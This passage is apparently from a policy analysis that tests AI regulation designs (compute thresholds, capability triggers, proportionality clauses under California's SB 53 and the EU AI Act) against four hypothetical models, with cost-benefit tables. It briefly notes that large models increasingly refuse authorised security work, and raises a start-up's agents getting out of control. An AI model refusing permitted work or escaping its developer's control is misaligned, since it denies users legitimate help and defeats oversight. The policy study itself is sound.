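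The timing of the comparison also weakens D's case. The Commission plans to compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, which normally comes before training. If D's start-up notified the Commission four months before release, the Commission would compare D with models only eight months ahead of it, though the leaders at release would be a year ahead. A start-up that follows the rules and notifies early therefore has a weaker case than it would if the Commission made the comparison at release.

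Whether the EU's systemic-risk rules apply to C depends first on whether the small firm judges that C matches the most advanced models, and then on whether the Commission designates it. The rules cover only general-purpose models, so the more exclusively the firm trains C to find software flaws, the stronger its argument that they do not apply. If B's own developer had distilled C, the Commission would probably treat B and C as one model and apply the full duties to C.

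Under the capability trigger, C's result depends most on who designs the test. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small open-weight models on flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Claude Mythos Preview, a limited-access model announced in April 2026. The small models reproduced much of the same analysis. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this did not show a cheap model could find the same flaws when told only to search a large body of code. Fort's team also acknowledged that building a working attack might take a model as strong as Mythos.

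C might therefore pass a test in which the evaluator points it to the right file, and fail one in which it has to find the file itself and then break in. Both tests are reasonable, since the first resembles an attack by an expert who uses C as an assistant and the second resembles an attack by someone with no skill. The trigger's wording, "with little human help", fits the second test better, so C's firm could honestly choose it.

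D's result depends more on the drafter's choice of trigger. A trigger with a fixed description would apply to D if the leading models of a year earlier had met it, but a relative trigger might not. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is "no more than a year behind" the best. D is right at that limit, and releasing it a month later could exclude it. The researchers chose this definition for research and policy discussion because it concerns what systems can do, and they accept that proxies such as compute and revenue are often more predictable for companies.

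Under the proportionality clause, all four results depend on judgement, and the developers judge first. A regulator might agree with A's developer that A needs the most care but still dispute every specific safeguard. C's firm might decide that checking customers' identities is enough, and learn only after an attack that a court expected it to monitor customers' activity as well.

### Ways out for each developer

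The large developer can easily reduce its duties under SB 53 by steering customers from A to B, which is nearly as good, took a fifth of the compute and needs no transparency report. The company does not have to trim a training run or hide anything, and it may prefer to sell B anyway because smaller models are usually cheaper to run.

A 10^25 threshold closes this route, because the developer would have to cut B's compute by a factor of six to get under it. The developer could still leave the riskiest specialised products to independent small firms and sell them B's outputs. Under EU rules, C's firm would have to count the compute that B used to generate private training text for C, but this would rarely put C over the threshold. If B has 200 billion parameters, it would have to generate about 15 trillion tokens to do so.

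D's start-up has little reason to avoid SB 53, because it would have to halve its training compute to escape a few inexpensive duties. To escape the EU's rules, it would have to cut its compute by a factor of 20, which would ruin the model.

C's firm could try to avoid a capability trigger by selling the model without the software that lets it search through code, and leaving customers to add their own. Fort argues that the strength of AI security work comes more from the whole system, including the expertise built into it, than from the model. If that is right, testing the model alone could understate what customers can do with it. A trigger that covers the model together with the tools customers are likely to use would be harder to avoid.

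Under the proportionality clause, C's firm could lower its estimate of the risk by stressing that its customers are defenders. The claim may well be true. Mayoral-Vilches built the small security model partly because large general-purpose models increasingly refuse to help with authorised security work. But an inspector would have to check who the customers are.

### When to lower a threshold

SB 53 would cover B if California lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, and would also cover many other models. A simple test is to lower a threshold if the harm averted among the newly covered models, weighted by its probability, exceeds their compliance cost. Let

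- n be the number of newly covered models,
- p the average probability that one of them causes a disaster if it has no extra duties,
- H the cost of a disaster,
- r the share of the danger that the duties remove,
- K the compliance cost per model.

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

n × p × r × H > n × K.

Covering twice as many similar models doubles both the benefit and the cost, so the ratio between them stays the same. The complaint that a lower threshold would cover "too many" models is therefore incomplete without a claim about how dangerous those models are.

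For n, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, which leaves about 84 between the two thresholds. The other numbers here are assumptions.

| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newly covered models (n) | 84 | 84 |
| Probability of a disaster per model (p) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of a disaster (H) | $10 billion | $10 billion |
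| Share of the danger removed (r) | 20% | 20% |
| Expected harm averted | $840 million | $168 million |
| Total compliance cost, at $5 million per model | $420 million | $420 million |
| Lower the threshold? | Yes | No |

The answer changes at a probability of 1 in 400, and a clean record would not be enough evidence to show whether the true probability is above or below that.

Limiting the change to large developers makes the decision easier. A company that already has a safety framework and a testing team for A could probably add B cheaply. If K falls to $1 million, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 2,000, and lowering the threshold is worthwhile in both cases. This is a good argument for a 10^25 threshold with a revenue test, provided that large developers' models are at least as risky as the average.

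### Why a lower threshold does not reach C

To cover C, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to about 10^24 FLOP. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a threshold at that level as the most cautious option, but one that may create needless burdens. Suppose the lower threshold would add 396 harmless models and four that resemble C, each with a 1 in 200 chance of causing a disaster. With the other assumptions unchanged, the duties would avert $40 million in expected harm and cost $2 billion. To break even, each C-like model would need a one in four chance of causing a disaster, 50 times the assumed probability.

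*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found a similar problem with limits on the computing power people use to run AI. Puri, a researcher at RAND, simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, costing a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would be more than enough for any of them. Puri also measured ordinary tasks such as spam detection and protein structure prediction, and each needed more computing power than any of the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop the ordinary work. These figures are for running models. A training threshold would have the same problem only if harmless models are as common at C's level as the example assumes.

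Puri analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one level of benchmark performance had fallen about tenfold in a year, though some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. If training compute fell at the same rate, lawmakers who set a threshold at 10^24 to cover C would have to lower it to 10^23 a year later to cover a model that performs as well. The Commission already uses 10^23 as its indicator for all general-purpose models.

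### Whether duties for D avert anything

The test also applies to a model that is already covered, and for D the important number is r. Safeguards on D would do little to stop hackers if they could download a better model. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on its narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The open-weight model was therefore four months behind, and D is a year behind.

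D's start-up could not rely on this argument under SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in similar form elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". This seems sensible, because otherwise every developer could point to another equally dangerous model and none would have to do anything. Some of D's danger also doesn't depend on what hackers can download. If the start-up's own agents got out of control, the existence of better models would not help.

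A one-year lag also doesn't always mean the same level of danger. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed came in April 2026, when it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A model a year behind the leaders in December 2026 is at a level from before those jumps, but one released in May 2027 with the same lag might not be. A regulator that exempted D for being a year behind would have to check what the leading models could do a year earlier.

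### Combining compute, capability and proportionality

Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues and Ansari all see compute as a first filter that needs other measures behind it. If those measures are a capability trigger and a proportionality clause, the design has three steps:

1. A compute threshold determines which developers must test their models.
2. The test results determine which duties apply.
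3. A proportionality clause determines how much work is enough to meet each duty.

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, with no revenue test. The testing requirement and the hacking duties then apply to both A and B. Their developer can use much of the same work for both models, which should keep B's compliance costs down. The main improvement over SB 53 is that this rule covers B.

The start-up also has to test D, but it can begin with a cheap test and stop if the model clearly fails. At the invented prices used earlier for the AI Act, all three hacking tests would cost only about 2% of the start-up's revenue. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions, which could spare D some of this testing. If D passes the tests, the duties apply to it even though it is behind, but under the proportionality clause they can reflect how much its safeguards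 would achieve. The design therefore handles D better than any of the five rules alone, although the start-up still has to wait for its test results.

The design fails for C. At 4 × 10^24 FLOP, C is below the compute threshold, so nobody has to test it. The capability trigger would probably have applied to C, but it is never checked, and the proportionality clause has no duty to adjust. Putting a capability trigger behind a compute threshold saves money on testing, partly by leaving models like C untested.

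Brundage and colleagues propose covering narrow systems like this by setting several thresholds, any one of which would be enough to bring a model under the rule. Lawmakers could require a hacking test for every model that a developer trains or markets for security work, whatever its size. The firm knows C's purpose before training, so this rule would be as predictable as a compute threshold, and with revenue of $40 million the firm could afford a cheap first test. It could avoid the test by calling C a code-review assistant, but C would then be harder to sell to the people who want it most.

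Another option is to control what C's firm can get from B. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that compute thresholds and company policies deal mainly with developers' duties and give little guidance on who else may obtain a capability. It proposes tiers of access, which could reuse the developers' own tests. B's developer might then have to check any customer who bought large amounts of output about software flaws. This would work only while customers had to use B through the developer's own service, because anyone with its weights could distil it in private.

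Regulators could also monitor C's use. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But most of the evidence comes from large commercial providers, and C may be small enough for customers to run on their own machines. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into the model.

A purpose-based test would cover C as described, because its firm set out to build a security product. It would miss a general-purpose model of the same size that turned out to be just as good at hacking without anyone planning it. That model's developer would have no duty to test for the ability, so people who wanted to use it might discover it first.
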